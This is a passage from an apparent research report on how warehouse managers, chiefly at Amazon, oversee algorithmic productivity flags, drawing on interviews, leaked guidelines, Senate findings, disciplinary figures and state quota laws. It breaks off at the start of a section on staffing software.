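Written reasons are useful if they refer to facts of the case. Many organisations would ask for them only when an overseer disagrees with the system, which makes agreeing easier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes requiring a reason for agreement too. Overseers may still paste the same sentence into every file, so auditors should check for this.

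Appeals reveal some of the misses, because a successful appeal usually means that the overseer let a wrong decision through. They don't reveal false alarms, since nobody appeals against a warning that a manager dropped. A low number of appeals doesn't show that oversight is working, because, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out, people may not know the procedure or may fear the consequences of using it. The paper recommends checking how accessible the procedure is, how often appeals succeed, whether the same problems recur and whether a different person re-examines the case. The last check is important because reviewers who hear appeals against their own decisions may just confirm them.

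Regulators may settle for much less than this. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists with empirical tests of overseers. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has been trained and has a stop button. It is cheap, but a company with oversight in name only could tick every box. Empirical tests give better evidence but need specialists, and companies might have to repeat them whenever the software or staff changes. The researchers suggest combining the two, using tests where the checklist result is unclear. They also warn that without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best available.

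### What each kind of evidence can show

Outsiders seldom get data good enough to calculate a hit rate, so most of what they know about overseers comes from less direct evidence.

Interviews are the best source on managers' motives. In an anonymous interview, a manager might admit that a deduction was a favour to a friend. But interviews are a poor guide to how well people oversee an algorithm, because people may not notice when it becomes less reliable. In the heart-sound experiment, the AI was wrong about all of the last ten recordings. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that it had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

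Employers can be just as mistaken about their own procedures. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many employers who automate recruitment were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement and did not realise it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

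Workers know whether anybody asked for their explanation and whether the reply addressed it, so their accounts are strong evidence about both, including the generic replies that some drivers received from Uber. Their accounts are weaker evidence about whether managers override the system, because a picker whose manager quietly deletes a flag may never learn that there was one. Interviews with workers will therefore tend to make managers look more passive than they are. Researchers who find their interviewees through unions or drivers' groups may also hear mostly from people who lost their case.

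Company documents show what overseers may do and what the company expects of them. The leaked Amazon guidelines show that managers had to ask for an explanation and could deduct time, but not whether they listened. Companies also choose which figures to publish. Amazon's figure for dismissals doesn't show how many flags managers dropped or should have dropped. Internal logs would be more useful than policies or press statements because the software creates them as the work happens, but outsiders usually see them only after a leak or a lawsuit.

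A court can order a company to produce those logs and can question the people who did the reviewing, so court records are unusually good evidence of whether a claim of "manual review" has any substance. But the cases that reach judgment are not typical, because somebody had to have the money or backing to sue and the company had to decide against settling. A ruling that a company failed to prove real oversight doesn't necessarily mean that nobody reviewed the decisions. Legal findings are also slow. The Dutch regulator fined Uber more than three years after the last events in the case, and the review process may have changed since.

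Experiments are the only one of these sources in which researchers routinely know the right answers, so they can measure hits and false alarms directly and change one condition at a time. But experiments leave out most of the supervisor's job. Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged isolated recordings in a quiet room, without patients or time pressure, and that the AI failed faster and more completely than a real system might. A warehouse manager who sees a picker's 44 minutes on the screen can walk over and look at the conveyor, but also has a target to meet and will have to work with the same picker tomorrow.

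## What do warehouse managers do when the system flags a worker?

A manager at an Amazon warehouse can dismiss a flag, confirm it or change the record behind it. That record starts when workers scan the barcodes on their badges at the start of a shift. Cheon and Erickson, who interviewed Amazon workers across the United States, found that almost everything else in the building has a barcode too, including items, shelves, containers and workstations. Each scan links a worker to an object, a place and a time, and managers can follow the results on a laptop during the shift.

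### From scans to a record

The software calculates three main measures from the scans: the rate, time off task and "takt time", the average number of seconds between scans.

In December 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's HELP Committee, which is responsible for labour, published an investigation of Amazon's warehouses. Workers told the staff about hourly targets of up to 350 items for stowing goods, 450 for picking and 600 for sealing small packages by machine, or one package every six seconds. One packer had 37 seconds per box, whether it held one item or thirty. Amazon says it has no fixed quotas. In a January 2020 letter, it used the term "target performance expectations", which the Senate staff considered the same thing.

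Time off task and rate measure different behaviour. At JFK8, Amazon told managers to set their tool to count only gaps of at least five minutes as time off task. A picker who stopped eight times for four minutes each would show no time off task, although the stops would still lower the picker's rate. A picker who stopped once for the same total of 32 minutes could get a written warning.

Amazon has since loosened its definition of time off task. In June 2021 it announced that it had begun averaging the figure over a longer period, which it didn't specify, according to Reuters' *Behind Amazon’s 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022). By 2024, Amazon was telling Senate staff that inactivity without a valid reason counted as "unknown idle time", and that time off task began only after more than an hour of it in one shift. The change probably matters less than it seems, because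 managers also issued warnings for unknown idle time.

Each week, Amazon compares the work rates of people who do the same job at the same warehouse, and the slowest 5% may face discipline once they have worked at least 160 hours for the company. Somebody is always in the slowest 5%, but in 2020 Amazon singled out only those in the group who had reached half their target or less.

### What the scanners miss

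Nearly all of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees said that the system often fails to reflect what they do. Scanners log workers out without warning, and a worker may not notice until after picking an item that the system hasn't recorded. When a conveyor stops, the software keeps counting missed targets for people who have nothing to pack.

Other work leaves no scans even when the system is working properly. Amazon workers call this "indirect" work, and it includes clearing empty containers, restocking stations and training newcomers. When one picker switched to delivering containers, she asked why managers had stopped scanning her badge, and her manager explained that they entered this work by hand. Another worker, who trained colleagues, had to enter a code herself, or the computer would treat her as idle. If someone forgets to enter the code, hours of work can look like a long absence.

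Sometimes the system's record of a worker is accurate but misleading. *Technological Transparency in the Workplace* (Miszczyński and Klimek, 2023) draws on 85 interviews conducted in 2017 with workers at Amazon's warehouse near Poznań, Poland. Pickers who couldn't find an item had to scan every other product in the container to prove it was missing. If the container was a drawer full of contact lenses, this took a quarter of an hour and lowered the picker's score. Other workers waited up to half an hour for colleagues to bring them goods, and their recorded performance fell while they waited.

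Some errors also favour workers. Cheon and Erickson collected examples of what workers call "tricks". One picker printed out the barcodes for shelves and items and scanned them in one place instead of walking around. A stower with ten copies of a book scanned the same copy ten times, then shelved the whole pile. Neighbours scanned an item for each other during toilet trips so that no gap appeared. None of this produces a flag, so a manager who looks only at flags will never correct it. Because Amazon compares workers with one another, inflated rates also make honest pickers look slower.

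### Bridging dead time

Cheon and Erickson's study is one of the most detailed accounts of what happens when a gap shows up. It draws on two years of ethnography, done almost entirely online because the researchers had little access to the warehouses. From September 2020, Cheon spent two or three hours a week reading three online communities run by Amazon workers, two on Reddit and one on Discord. She then read them for at least twenty hours a week during two periods of about two months each. She also interviewed 16 members, who worked at 16 warehouses in 12 states, for an average of 81 minutes. None was a manager, though some had helped managers run a shift.

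A worker can explain a gap between two scans to a manager, who can then clear the worker. One interviewee called this "bridging" dead time. Workers gave slightly different thresholds for when managers start asking questions, mostly between two and five minutes of inactivity. One said that more than two hours of inactivity in total leads to instant dismissal.

The guidelines for JFK8 set nearly the same upper limit, prescribing dismissal for two hours or more of time off task in a single day. For 60 to 119 minutes, they prescribe a final written warning. Penalties are steeper for workers with earlier warnings. A worker who already has a final warning for time off task can be dismissed for another 30 minutes within a year.

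The guidelines made it easier to clear a flag than to confirm one. A line manager could deduct time on the spot after a conversation on the warehouse floor. The manager needed approval from human resources to issue a warning. In cases serious enough for a final warning or dismissal, the manager and human resources had to question the worker together in an office and obtain a written statement. Most permanent workers with at least 90 days' service could appeal certain penalties to the site leader or to a panel made up mostly of fellow workers, but agency workers could not.

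If the worker with the highest total had a genuine excuse, the guidelines suggested that the manager question the worker with the next highest. So a manager who excused one picker could end up issuing a warning to another, who would otherwise have escaped attention that day.

Cheon and Erickson's interviewees described the conversations as hard to predict. One said managers sometimes believed his explanation for 20 minutes of inactivity and sometimes gave him a verbal warning for something he considered beyond his control.

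The Senate staff obtained a written record of how one manager handled a worker's idle time. On 22 December 2023, the worker accumulated 48 minutes of unknown idle time in one morning and explained that he had gone to the toilet several times. The manager exempted 14 minutes for walking there and back, checked that the toilet had been open, and issued a first written warning for the remaining 34 minutes. The threshold for a warning was about 30 minutes at JFK8 and at another warehouse whose worker spoke to the Senate staff. If the same threshold applied here, exempting another five minutes would have spared the worker the warning.

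The manager asked for an explanation, checked part of it and changed the total rather than simply accepting the system's flag. The manager also decided that walking to the toilet was legitimate but using it was not. Nothing in the record suggests that the software required this distinction, which may have come from Amazon's rules or the manager's own view. The case comes from a spreadsheet of disciplinary actions, which would leave out workers whose explanations were accepted in full, so it can't show how often that happens.

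Workers find it harder to remember and explain idle time when the warning comes late. The JFK8 guidelines required managers to deliver a warning by the end of the worker's next shift, but the Senate staff found two cases in the spreadsheet where the warning came more than ten days after the idle time. One worker told the staff that she kept a notebook to help her remember what she had been doing, and another used the timer on a watch.

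### Trust and edited hours

Two of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees said it helped to be on good terms with the manager. In one case, the system had recorded an hour of work as a break, and the manager believed the worker when she said this was wrong. She thought she had been lucky, and that the same error could cause trouble for colleagues whom managers trusted less.

A manager can have good reasons to trust a worker who has always told the truth. But new workers and those who rarely talk to their manager haven't had the chance to earn that trust, and they may lose minutes that a colleague the manager knows better would keep. Cheon and Erickson didn't compare similar cases, so they can't show how large this effect is.

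Managers use the same discretion when they enforce the rate. A picker recalled that at one warehouse, managers treated even 99.6% of the target as underperformance unless they thought the worker had an excuse. Other workers complained that some managers constantly watched a particular worker's figures to give that person a hard time.

One worker also described managers who edit labour records so that low throughput per hour doesn't reflect badly on them. They open a worker's activity record, choose from a list of options and "hide hours in the system". Throughput per hour is the volume of goods divided by the hours worked. For example, a team that handles 12,000 items in 60 hours has a throughput of 200 an hour. If the manager moves five of those hours to a category that doesn't count, the figure rises to about 218.

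The effect on workers is hard to predict. An edit that hides an idle hour could also spare someone a warning.

There is much less evidence for such edits than for bridging. Cheon and Erickson's description of hidden hours comes from one worker. Workers can see that an hour has disappeared from their record, but only managers can say why. The interviewees had also joined online communities where people often discuss problems with rates, so they may have had worse experiences than most workers.

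Cheon and Erickson call the manager a "context prober", someone who checks whether a low number has a special cause but doesn't question the measure itself. For the workers they interviewed, the main source of uncertainty was the manager, who could soften or worsen the consequences of what the software recorded.

### Managers as messengers

Earlier fieldwork found that managers had much less discretion. Briken and Taylor (2018) wrote that managers execute decisions based on data. They studied Amazon workers in Britain when jobs were scarce, agencies supplied many of the staff, and the unemployed risked losing benefits. A manager in such a warehouse has little need to negotiate over 15 minutes, because workers are easy to replace.

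Gent's *Cyberboss* (2024) grew out of a 2018 doctoral thesis on British warehouses and delivery work. According to *The Last Manager*, Kohlbry's review of the book, nobody in these workplaces could tell Gent how the targets were set, and people treated them as beyond question. The software directed supervisors to workers who had missed a target and left managers with what Gent calls "humanistic intervention", which mostly means talking to people to keep the work flowing. Cheon and Erickson add that Gent saw managers withdraw from the shop floor as the software took over.

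Delfanti's term for the Italian warehouse he studied, "augmented despotism", could fit managers who make their own decisions or managers who just pass on what the screen shows. In either case, software that shows them every picker's rate and breaks gives them more power over pickers.

Some of the Senate staff's evidence supports Gent. In at least several American warehouses, a program called Apollo gives low-level managers a list of audits, and they have to perform a certain number each day on the slowest workers. The program also supplies the questions, so a manager who follows the script is carrying out a decision that somebody else made. In one audit, for example, the manager records whether a worker needs less than a second to read the screen and identify the number of items.

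Cheon and Erickson, however, reject the idea that algorithmic management leaves warehouse managers without agency. Separating time off task from the rate resolves much of the disagreement. Managers have some influence over time off task, since the JFK8 guidelines, the warning from December 2023 and the workers' accounts all describe them deducting minutes. They have less influence over the rate. They can correct the hours used to calculate it, but they don't set the target and may not understand the score. In Poznań, line managers couldn't tell pickers whether the system counted an item as small or large. When one picker asked for her score, her team leader read "one hundred and ten" off the screen, and the picker asked whether this was "a sacred oracle".

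Differences between the workplaces also partly explain why the findings differ. At the British warehouse, managers did not have to hear a worker's excuse before a text message confirmed or cancelled the next shift. Amazon's American warehouses employ people directly and have a formal warning procedure that requires a conversation with the worker. The choice of interviewees probably explains less, because Gent, like Cheon and Erickson, relied mainly on interviews with workers.

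The interviews show that managers sometimes use their discretion to clear a flag, but how often they do so remains in dispute. It could be one flag in three or one in fifty, and the interviews aren't enough to determine which.

### Amazon's statement of 2019

Amazon has given conflicting accounts of the role supervisors play when its system flags a worker. In September 2018, a lawyer for the company wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise, about a dismissal at a Baltimore warehouse. Lecher (2019), in *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'*, published the lawyer's description of a system that generates warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon told Lecher that supervisors could override the process.

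In KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, Amazon called automatic dismissal "absolutely not true" and said that the lawyer had been wrong about the system's power to make decisions. But the lawyer had also said that managers went out every day to ask workers about unexplained absences, and could stop a warning if the answer satisfied them.

The two accounts are more alike than they seem, since both fit what Wood calls high automation, where a decision takes effect unless a manager steps in. Amazon's statement shows at most that in 2019 managers had the power to step in. The company didn't report how often they did.

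Amazon's Baltimore warehouse fired about 300 full-time workers, roughly a tenth of its workforce, for low productivity in around a year, according to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*. This is hard to reconcile with Amazon's figure, reported by Motherboard, that less than 1% of terminations in 2019 were for time off task or missed targets. But the figures cover different years, and Baltimore may have been unusually strict.

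### 13,000 notices in a year

In 2022, Reuters published the most detailed figures, taken from papers that Amazon had filed in a dispute over the dismissal of Gerald Bryson, a worker at its JFK8 warehouse. The figures cover the year to April 2020 and count what Amazon called "disciplines", which included warnings, suspensions and dismissals.

| Warehouse | Notices | Approximate workforce | Notices per worker |
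|---|---|---|---|
| JFK8, New York | more than 13,000 | 5,300 | 2.5 |
| Robbinsville, New Jersey | more than 15,000 | 4,200 | 3.6 |
| North Haven, Connecticut | more than 5,000 | 4,800 | 1.0 |

The last column overstates what a typical worker received, because turnover was so high that far more than 5,300 people must have worked at JFK8 during the year. The workforce figures for the other two warehouses date from December 2020, after the period in question.

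The personnel files show that small shortfalls could lead to a notice. A worker in Carteret, New Jersey, got a reprimand for six minutes off task, issued before the shift ended. Management warned another worker that he could lose his job when he reached 94% of a productivity target after weeks of exceeding it. A picker in New York got a notice for four errors in a week with more than 15,800 correct picks.

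Bryson, who counted stock, got a notice for 22 errors and slowed down to count more carefully. He then got another for counting 295 items an hour instead of 478. Each notice may have been accurate, but a supervisor who read them together could have seen that he was working more slowly to avoid errors.

Amazon replied that these notices didn't reflect its current policies. It also said that less than a quarter of its feedback concerned room for improvement, and that most of this was about attendance. Reuters couldn't verify either figure without the full records. However, Amazon admitted that some managers had disciplined workers they should have coached. If that is right, managers' discretion sometimes led to harsher treatment than company policy required.

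In one of the files, a manager in North Haven confronted a dock worker about leaving his post and doubted his explanation that he had gone to fetch a tool. The worker swore at him. The manager emailed human resources three times to press for discipline over the swearing, and the company eventually put the worker on probation. So questioning a worker about an absence can lead to a new offence, even if the absence has an innocent explanation.

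These figures don't show how many flags managers dropped. Workers in Robbinsville received more than three times as many notices per person as those in North Haven. Managers in Robbinsville may have been stricter, but differences in the type of work, staff turnover or the number of flags could also explain the gap.

### When speed discipline stopped, and when workers ran short

In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Amazon temporarily stopped disciplining workers for low speed and poor quality. An internal team that later reviewed the effects noticed that managers had begun to issue more warnings for behaviour, attendance and safety instead, according to documents obtained by the Senate staff.

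The change suggests that some managers wanted to keep pressuring workers in other ways once the system stopped flagging slow work. If they had only been passing on what it flagged, they would have had no reason to look for other offences. But the pandemic may itself have increased absences and led to new safety rules that workers could break. Without the individual warnings, it is hard to tell how many replaced the ones Amazon had suspended.

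Michael Garrigan, an entry-level manager in Amazon's warehouses in Phoenix, Arizona, from 2020 to early 2022, recalled that the company was so worried about losing people that it "rolled back all the policies" managers had to enforce. In *Amazon's warehouse problems?* (Mellor, 2022), he says managers joked that it didn't matter what they wrote workers up for, because human resources would exempt it anyway. According to Garrigan, it was almost impossible for a worker to get fired.

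An internal Amazon memo from mid-2021 predicted that the company would exhaust the available workforce in the Phoenix area that year. It put annual staff turnover in Amazon's US warehouses at 159% in 2020, up from 123% in 2019. Amazon replied that the memo was a draft that didn't represent the actual situation, and that the company was still hiring well in Phoenix.

The JFK8 guidelines make Garrigan's account plausible, though he is only one former manager and worked in a city where Amazon expected an especially severe shortage. If warnings in Phoenix also needed approval from human resources, that department could relax discipline across a whole warehouse without changing the software or persuading any line managers.

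These waivers count as overrides, but they had little to do with whether the flags were right. They helped workers who had spent an hour in the break room as much as those with a broken scanner, and both groups could expect to lose the protection once Amazon found it easier to hire. Managers also override staffing software for similar reasons when they need to fill a shift.

### Quota laws since 2024

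Several American states now regulate warehouse quotas, and their investigations provide newer evidence than the 2020 notices. In May 2024, California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon a total of $5.9 million over two warehouses east of Los Angeles (Fortune, 2024). The commissioner's office alleged that Amazon had not told workers about their quotas, so they faced discipline without knowing why (CalMatters, 2024). A worker at one of the warehouses said that people who missed their rate were written up or verbally coached. KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* reports that Amazon appealed and said it has no fixed quotas.

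Secret targets also weaken human oversight. A worker who doesn't know the target can explain a delay but can't argue that the system applied the wrong number. The interviews in Poznań show that the manager may not know the target either. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fights States on Defining Quotas in Warehouse Safety Laws* describes the company's disputes with several states over what counts as a quota. If a weekly comparison with other workers falls outside the definition, Amazon may not have to disclose the number used to decide who gets a warning.

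Other employers track their workers just as closely. In April 2025, a distribution centre of the supermarket chain Safeway received the first citations Washington State issued under a quota law that had taken effect the previous July. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries reported in *Warehouse quota violations result in fines for Auburn distribution center* (2025) that Safeway often tracked toilet and meal breaks to the minute to enforce frequently changing quotas. The fines totalled just over $26,000.

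The state had less success against Amazon under its general safety rules. It cited the company for a pace of work that risked injuring people, but a judge dismissed the case in July 2024, which Amazon said was for lack of evidence (Claims Journal, 2024). Minnesota has fined 15 warehouses, including $10,500 for Amazon's in Shakopee, but mostly for lacking injury-prevention programmes (Star Tribune, *Inside Amazon’s Shakopee warehouse, new state law puts spotlight on worker safety*).

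In early November 2026, New York's labour department opened an investigation into JFK8, the warehouse whose guidelines and notices supply much of the evidence on how managers handle flags. *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*, published by Open Society Foundations, which supports the union's campaign, reports the union's view that Amazon has sidestepped the state's 2022 quota law and ignored a 2024 law on preventing injuries. The investigators may be able to learn more about managers than Reuters could. The spreadsheet that Amazon gave the Senate staff records how many minutes a manager exempted before issuing a warning. If JFK8 keeps similar records for workers who got no warning, investigators could use them to see how often managers there clear a flag.

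## How do managers respond when the system also controls them?

The software that measures workers also measures their managers. In Amazon's Polish warehouses, the most important figure is the rate, which the company calculates for both individuals and whole shifts. The company also uses it to judge the managers in charge. A manager who accepts a picker's excuse may still have to explain the shift's result to a superior.

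Miszczyński and colleagues interviewed 26 of these managers, who could explain their own reasons and describe what they hide from their superiors.

### The 26 managers

Miszczyński and colleagues conducted the interviews in two rounds and covered two warehouses. The managers came from levels 4 to 6 of Amazon's hierarchy, between floor workers and top management.

| Level | Typical jobs | Interviewed 2018–2019 | Interviewed 2023–2025 |
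|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | New area managers, safety staff, junior human resources staff | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | Experienced area managers | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | Operations managers, heads of shifts and departments | 3 | 5 |

Eighteen of the 26 had worked for Amazon for two to five years. Not all of them handled flags, since level 4 includes safety and human resources staff.

The researchers call the Polish warehouses an extreme case. Amazon uses them to serve foreign customers, mostly in Germany, at lower cost. Few workers in Poland belong to a union, and sector-wide bargaining is weak, so workers and managers have few formal ways to dispute a metric.

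### What managers can still decide

Managers choose how to talk to a worker about a low work rate. One level 6 manager described asking a man why he was 20% slower than others on the same line, then whether something had broken and why he hadn't reported it. The manager presented this as a way to avoid specific numbers, although the first question included one. Miszczyński and colleagues see such conversations as a form of protection, because workers get a chance to justify themselves. The conversations may also just be a politer way of enforcing the target. The manager didn't say what happened to workers who had no good answer.

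Managers can also accept an excuse and set the figures aside. Another level 6 manager said that if a computer had broken, "we can discredit those standards and reports". This is an override on the merits, like deducting the 15 minutes for a stopped conveyor. But a third said that the extra work and explaining meant managers could not keep doing this for long. If, unlike at JFK8, clearing a worker in Poland takes more effort than penalising one, managers there have an incentive to let the system's flags stand.

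Managers can also argue about annual and half-yearly evaluations. A level 4 manager described defending workers with Amazon's Leadership Principles, the company's official list of values. To reject a poor evaluation or support a promotion, managers would list the ways the person had lived up to these principles.

One team assigned jobs based on workers' abilities and how much it trusted them. Its manager explained that an older person could load packages but would probably struggle with a scanner whose text was too small. Assigning jobs this way may have spared some people a low score, but it did not fix the small text and could keep an older worker with good eyesight out of a better job.

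The most detailed accounts concern forecasts. Central systems predict how many goods will arrive and how many orders customers will place, and almost all the managers doubted that the predictions were reliable. One said that three or four systems predicted deliveries and unloading without "seeing" each other, so a crystal ball would work as well. The same manager recalled that everyone at the warehouse knew Germans ordered more during a rainy summer, so managers there prepared overtime and called the temp agencies. According to this manager, a whole team in Seattle apparently did not connect the rain with the orders.

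Another level 6 manager estimated the forecasting error at up to 40 or 50%. The team corrected the plan by hand, using leave or overtime, without telling higher managers. The team could explain any discrepancy afterwards with "a good, cohesive narrative". Some managers kept their own spreadsheets for this purpose.

None of the managers quoted describes changing a target or the way the software calculates a score. Most of the accounts of overruling scores and forecasts come from level 6, the most senior group. The level 4 managers, who include the new area managers, appear more often in passages about keeping quiet. These quotations suggest that the managers who talk to workers most may have the least freedom to depart from the system, though they can't show how common overruling or keeping quiet is at each level.

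### What they do in public

At the start of each shift and again after lunch, managers lead a stand-up meeting of about five minutes. Following a script, they thank the workers for their hard work, celebrate "small wins" and announce the next target. One manager sometimes wondered who the meeting was for, since the workers were only waiting for it to end.

Managers also hand out tokens that productive workers can exchange for gadgets. Staff call them "Bezosy", after Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos. A level 5 manager disliked the tokens but worried that refusing would look like a lack of engagement. Another dismissed the posters calling Amazon the number one employer as "propaganda".

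The same caution affects what senior managers learn about the software. Managers track their results on boards that colour each metric, and one said everything had to "show green" even though some metrics contradict each other. Another said everyone was afraid to discuss the "pink" ones. When a team quietly corrects a bad forecast and then reports good results, its superiors have little reason to suspect the forecast was bad.

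### What happens to managers who object

A level 4 manager who asked two or three questions at the end of a meeting with other sites was reprimanded the next day for supposedly making the warehouse look bad. The manager said that on European calls, French and British colleagues could openly say that something couldn't be done, but Polish managers were forbidden to.

A level 6 manager had sided with employees against human resources "a bit too often". According to the manager, the department then withdrew its support and gave no warning that someone was "setting a trap".

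These are the managers' own accounts, and someone in human resources might tell either story differently. But a few such stories may be enough to discourage others. A third manager had learned to stay silent in meetings, because asking an awkward question while the senior team said nothing would only bring stress and enemies. Job losses probably add to the caution. One area manager was the only one left from a team of about ten, but didn't say that anyone had lost a job for speaking up.

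The Platform Work Directive's protection from reprisals would not have helped the two managers who objected, since the directive almost certainly doesn't cover warehouses.

### Resistance kept out of sight

Miszczyński and colleagues interpret all this as "infrapolitics", James C. Scott's 1990 term for resistance that people hide from those with power over them because open protest would be too dangerous. Typical forms are gossip, coded language and deliberately slow work. Scott contrasts the "public transcript", what people say and do in front of the powerful, with the "hidden transcript" they share among themselves. In the Polish warehouses, the stand-up is part of the public transcript and the private spreadsheet is part of the hidden one.

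Delay is one hidden form of resistance. One manager who disagreed with a superior did things the superior's way, "in a kind of Italian strike". The expression usually refers to workers following instructions so literally or slowly that little gets done.

"Resistance" seems too strong a word for some of what the managers described. A manager who arranges overtime because it is raining in Germany is doing the job well, and the company benefits. The researchers accept this, and write that managers often resist "in favour of capital". Accepting a broken computer as an excuse may not be resistance either. The manager who described it said that managers "have the ability to treat each situation individually", which suggests they are allowed to make such exceptions. Amazon's rules at JFK8 required a similar deduction.

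That leaves little evidence that managers are lenient to help a worker and hide it from their superiors. In the clearest example, managers used the Leadership Principles to defend someone with a poor evaluation, but they made the argument openly and hid only their reasons. There is much stronger evidence that managers secretly correct forecasts.

### Does hidden leniency count as oversight?

A manager who investigates a low score, finds it unfair and removes the penalty has prevented harm to the worker, which is the standard by which Gaube and colleagues judge oversight. Where objecting openly leads to a reprimand, a manager may be able to help only in secret.

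But leniency of this kind leaves no reliable record. Managers may not record the idle periods they forgive, and the reasons they do write down may not be their real ones. An auditor who reads an evaluation full of Leadership Principles will see which values the worker supposedly showed, but not that the manager considered the productivity score meaningless. A false explanation is arguably worse than none, because it hides the manager's disagreement.

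Leniency also depends on a worker's relationship with the manager. The team that assigned jobs partly by trust had no official rule that workers could read or invoke. The workers whom Cheon and Erickson interviewed also thought that being on good terms with a manager helped. If a manager quietly forgives one picker and not another, the second can't easily complain of unequal treatment, since the leniency was unofficial.

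The most serious problem is that the system stays as it was. Suppose a faulty scanner produces 20 wrong flags a week, spread evenly over four shifts. Managers on two of the shifts notice and quietly clear theirs, while the other two pass them through. Ten workers a week escape a penalty and ten do not, which adds up to 520 undeserved penalties in a year. Now suppose that nobody clears anything, but one manager reports the fault in the first week and engineers repair it after four. The total is 80. (The numbers are invented, and the comparison assumes that somebody acts on the report.)

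Hidden corrections can make the software look better than it is. Miszczyński and colleagues argue that when managers make up for a flawed forecast, central management takes the good result as proof that the system is robust. They also argue that a manager who softens a harsh decision can make the whole arrangement seem flexible and fair, which provides what they call a "moral alibi" for it.

This last argument goes too far if it implies that managers should stop. A worker who avoids an unfair warning benefits immediately, while the reform that harsher treatment might provoke may never come. The argument also applies to open overrides, since they make a system look humane as well. Secrecy adds a further problem, because nobody can use a hidden correction to find the fault or check whether the manager is being fair.

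Hidden leniency can be oversight of a single decision, but not of the system. It is also poor support for a company's claim to have human oversight, because managers who have to conceal their changes probably lack the authority that the EU guidelines require, or believe they lack it.

### Can many small acts add up?

Scott responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that small acts of resistance can change the structure itself if enough people repeat them often enough. Critics such as the organisation scholar Alessia Contu doubt this. She calls such acts "decaf resistance" because they let people feel they are resisting without changing who has power.

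Miszczyński and colleagues describe how the change might happen in a warehouse. Managers share ways to get around a metric, then come to treat certain indicators as unrealistic, and perhaps coordinate slow work across shifts. Eventually the company might redefine the metric or turn a recurring exception into a formal rule. For example, if every manager forgives scans lost to the same faulty conveyor, head office might start excluding that time automatically.

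The researchers present this as a possibility and give no example of a metric that changed in this way. The managers shared some practices, such as joking about forecasts and using company slogans in evaluations, so the first step seems realistic. For the later steps, the researchers cite other work, including a study by Cioce and colleagues of migrant workers in Italian logistics, which links informal cultures of resistance to action that unions later took up. The Polish managers had much weaker support than those workers, who could turn to a union.

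More direct evidence about how companies respond comes from food and grocery delivery. For *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) conducted 37 interviews with 17 managers who had worked for ten platforms, asking what platforms do about couriers who try to outwit the software. Earlier research had found, for instance, that some couriers faked their GPS location to avoid penalties for leaving their delivery zone.

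According to Dasgupta and colleagues, platforms notice such tricks, interpret them and then respond, though not to every trick in the same way. When workers find gaps, the platforms close them, so workers' small acts unintentionally add up to tighter controls that favour the company.

Couriers are an imperfect comparison for warehouse managers. A courier who fakes a location works against the platform, but a manager who corrects a forecast or keeps a decent worker may save the company money, so Amazon would have less reason to stop that manager. Delivery platforms also continually adjust their controls through experiments, while traditional employers tend to have formal procedures for handling conflict.

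Still, the delivery study exposes a difficulty in Scott's argument. Quiet exceptions can change a rule only if someone with power over it notices them, and the company can then either fix the rule or take away the manager's discretion. Its choice will depend partly on whether anyone can bargain with it. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, 2024) describes intense negotiations in German logistics involving managers, data scientists and workers' representatives. An exception has a better chance of becoming a rule there than in a Polish warehouse where asking questions at a meeting can lead to a reprimand.

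Managers' help can also make workers more willing to accept a metric. Vieira's blog post *Algorithmic Mangement*, which draws on fieldwork in grocery delivery, describes managers who stepped back from direct control and became "algorithmic coaches", focused on helping workers meet the software's targets. Workers cheerfully went along with the targets despite exhaustion and even accidents, although the targets were visibly unrealistic. Such a coach may be kind and may prevent many flags, but does not challenge the target.

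The European University Institute's *Quo vadis employment relationship?* (2025), a summary of Vieira's doctoral thesis on conventional employers, concludes that algorithmic management may provoke resistance or lead to "resentful compliance". The thesis draws on two large European surveys and on company case studies with workers and managers. Resentment could in principle contribute to the kind of collective pressure Scott has in mind, but according to the thesis, compliance is more likely to benefit the employer.

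So far, the evidence is stronger against the idea that managers' leniency gradually leads to better rules than for it. Researchers have observed platforms closing gaps, but the idea that leniency improves the rules is still mostly a theory.

### Who agreed to talk

Miszczyński and colleagues recruited interviewees through informal networks and by asking managers to suggest others. They acknowledge that this method can attract frustrated people, who may be more willing to talk and may know others who feel the same. Managers who trust the forecasts and enforce every target without regret had less reason to take part. Fear could also have biased the sample the other way, by keeping away managers with the most to hide.

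As a precaution, the researchers held the interviews outside working hours and away from the warehouses, didn't reveal the study's full aims, and tried not to prompt stories of resistance, which they had not planned to study. They also looked for cases that didn't fit the pattern and compared managers' accounts with internal documents and dashboards.

These checks work better for a claim that a forecast was wrong, which a dashboard can show, than for a claim that a manager forgave a worker out of sympathy. People tend to describe their own motives kindly. In the published excerpts, the managers who spoke of listening to workers' excuses did not describe refusing a reasonable one, though workers elsewhere have described managers doing so.

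The article doesn't report how many of the 26 softened a decision, or how often. It also omits the date and warehouse of each quotation to protect the speakers. This is sensible, but without knowing whether a remark dates from 2018 or 2025, readers can't compare the two rounds of interviews to see whether managers gained or lost discretion. That comparison would have helped test whether small acts have a cumulative effect.

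Interviewing both managers and workers at the same workplace would deal with some of these problems. *Lost in Automation*, the study of three Spanish dark stores published in *Work and Occupations* in November 2025, does this. If a manager claims to go easy on slow pickers, the pickers can confirm or dispute it. Studying three sites also helps to separate the effect of the software from that of one unusually kind or strict boss.

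## When do managers override staffing software, and who benefits?

The managers in Poland corrected Amazon's forecasts quietly, using overtime and private spreadsheets. Some managers in the United States have objected to similar software in writing. In June and July 2026, Business Insider published two reports on programs Amazon was testing to decide where in a warehouse people should work. According to the internal planning documents and Slack messages behind the reports, managers resisted the software so persistently that Amazon planned to limit their power to override it.

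### What the software recommends

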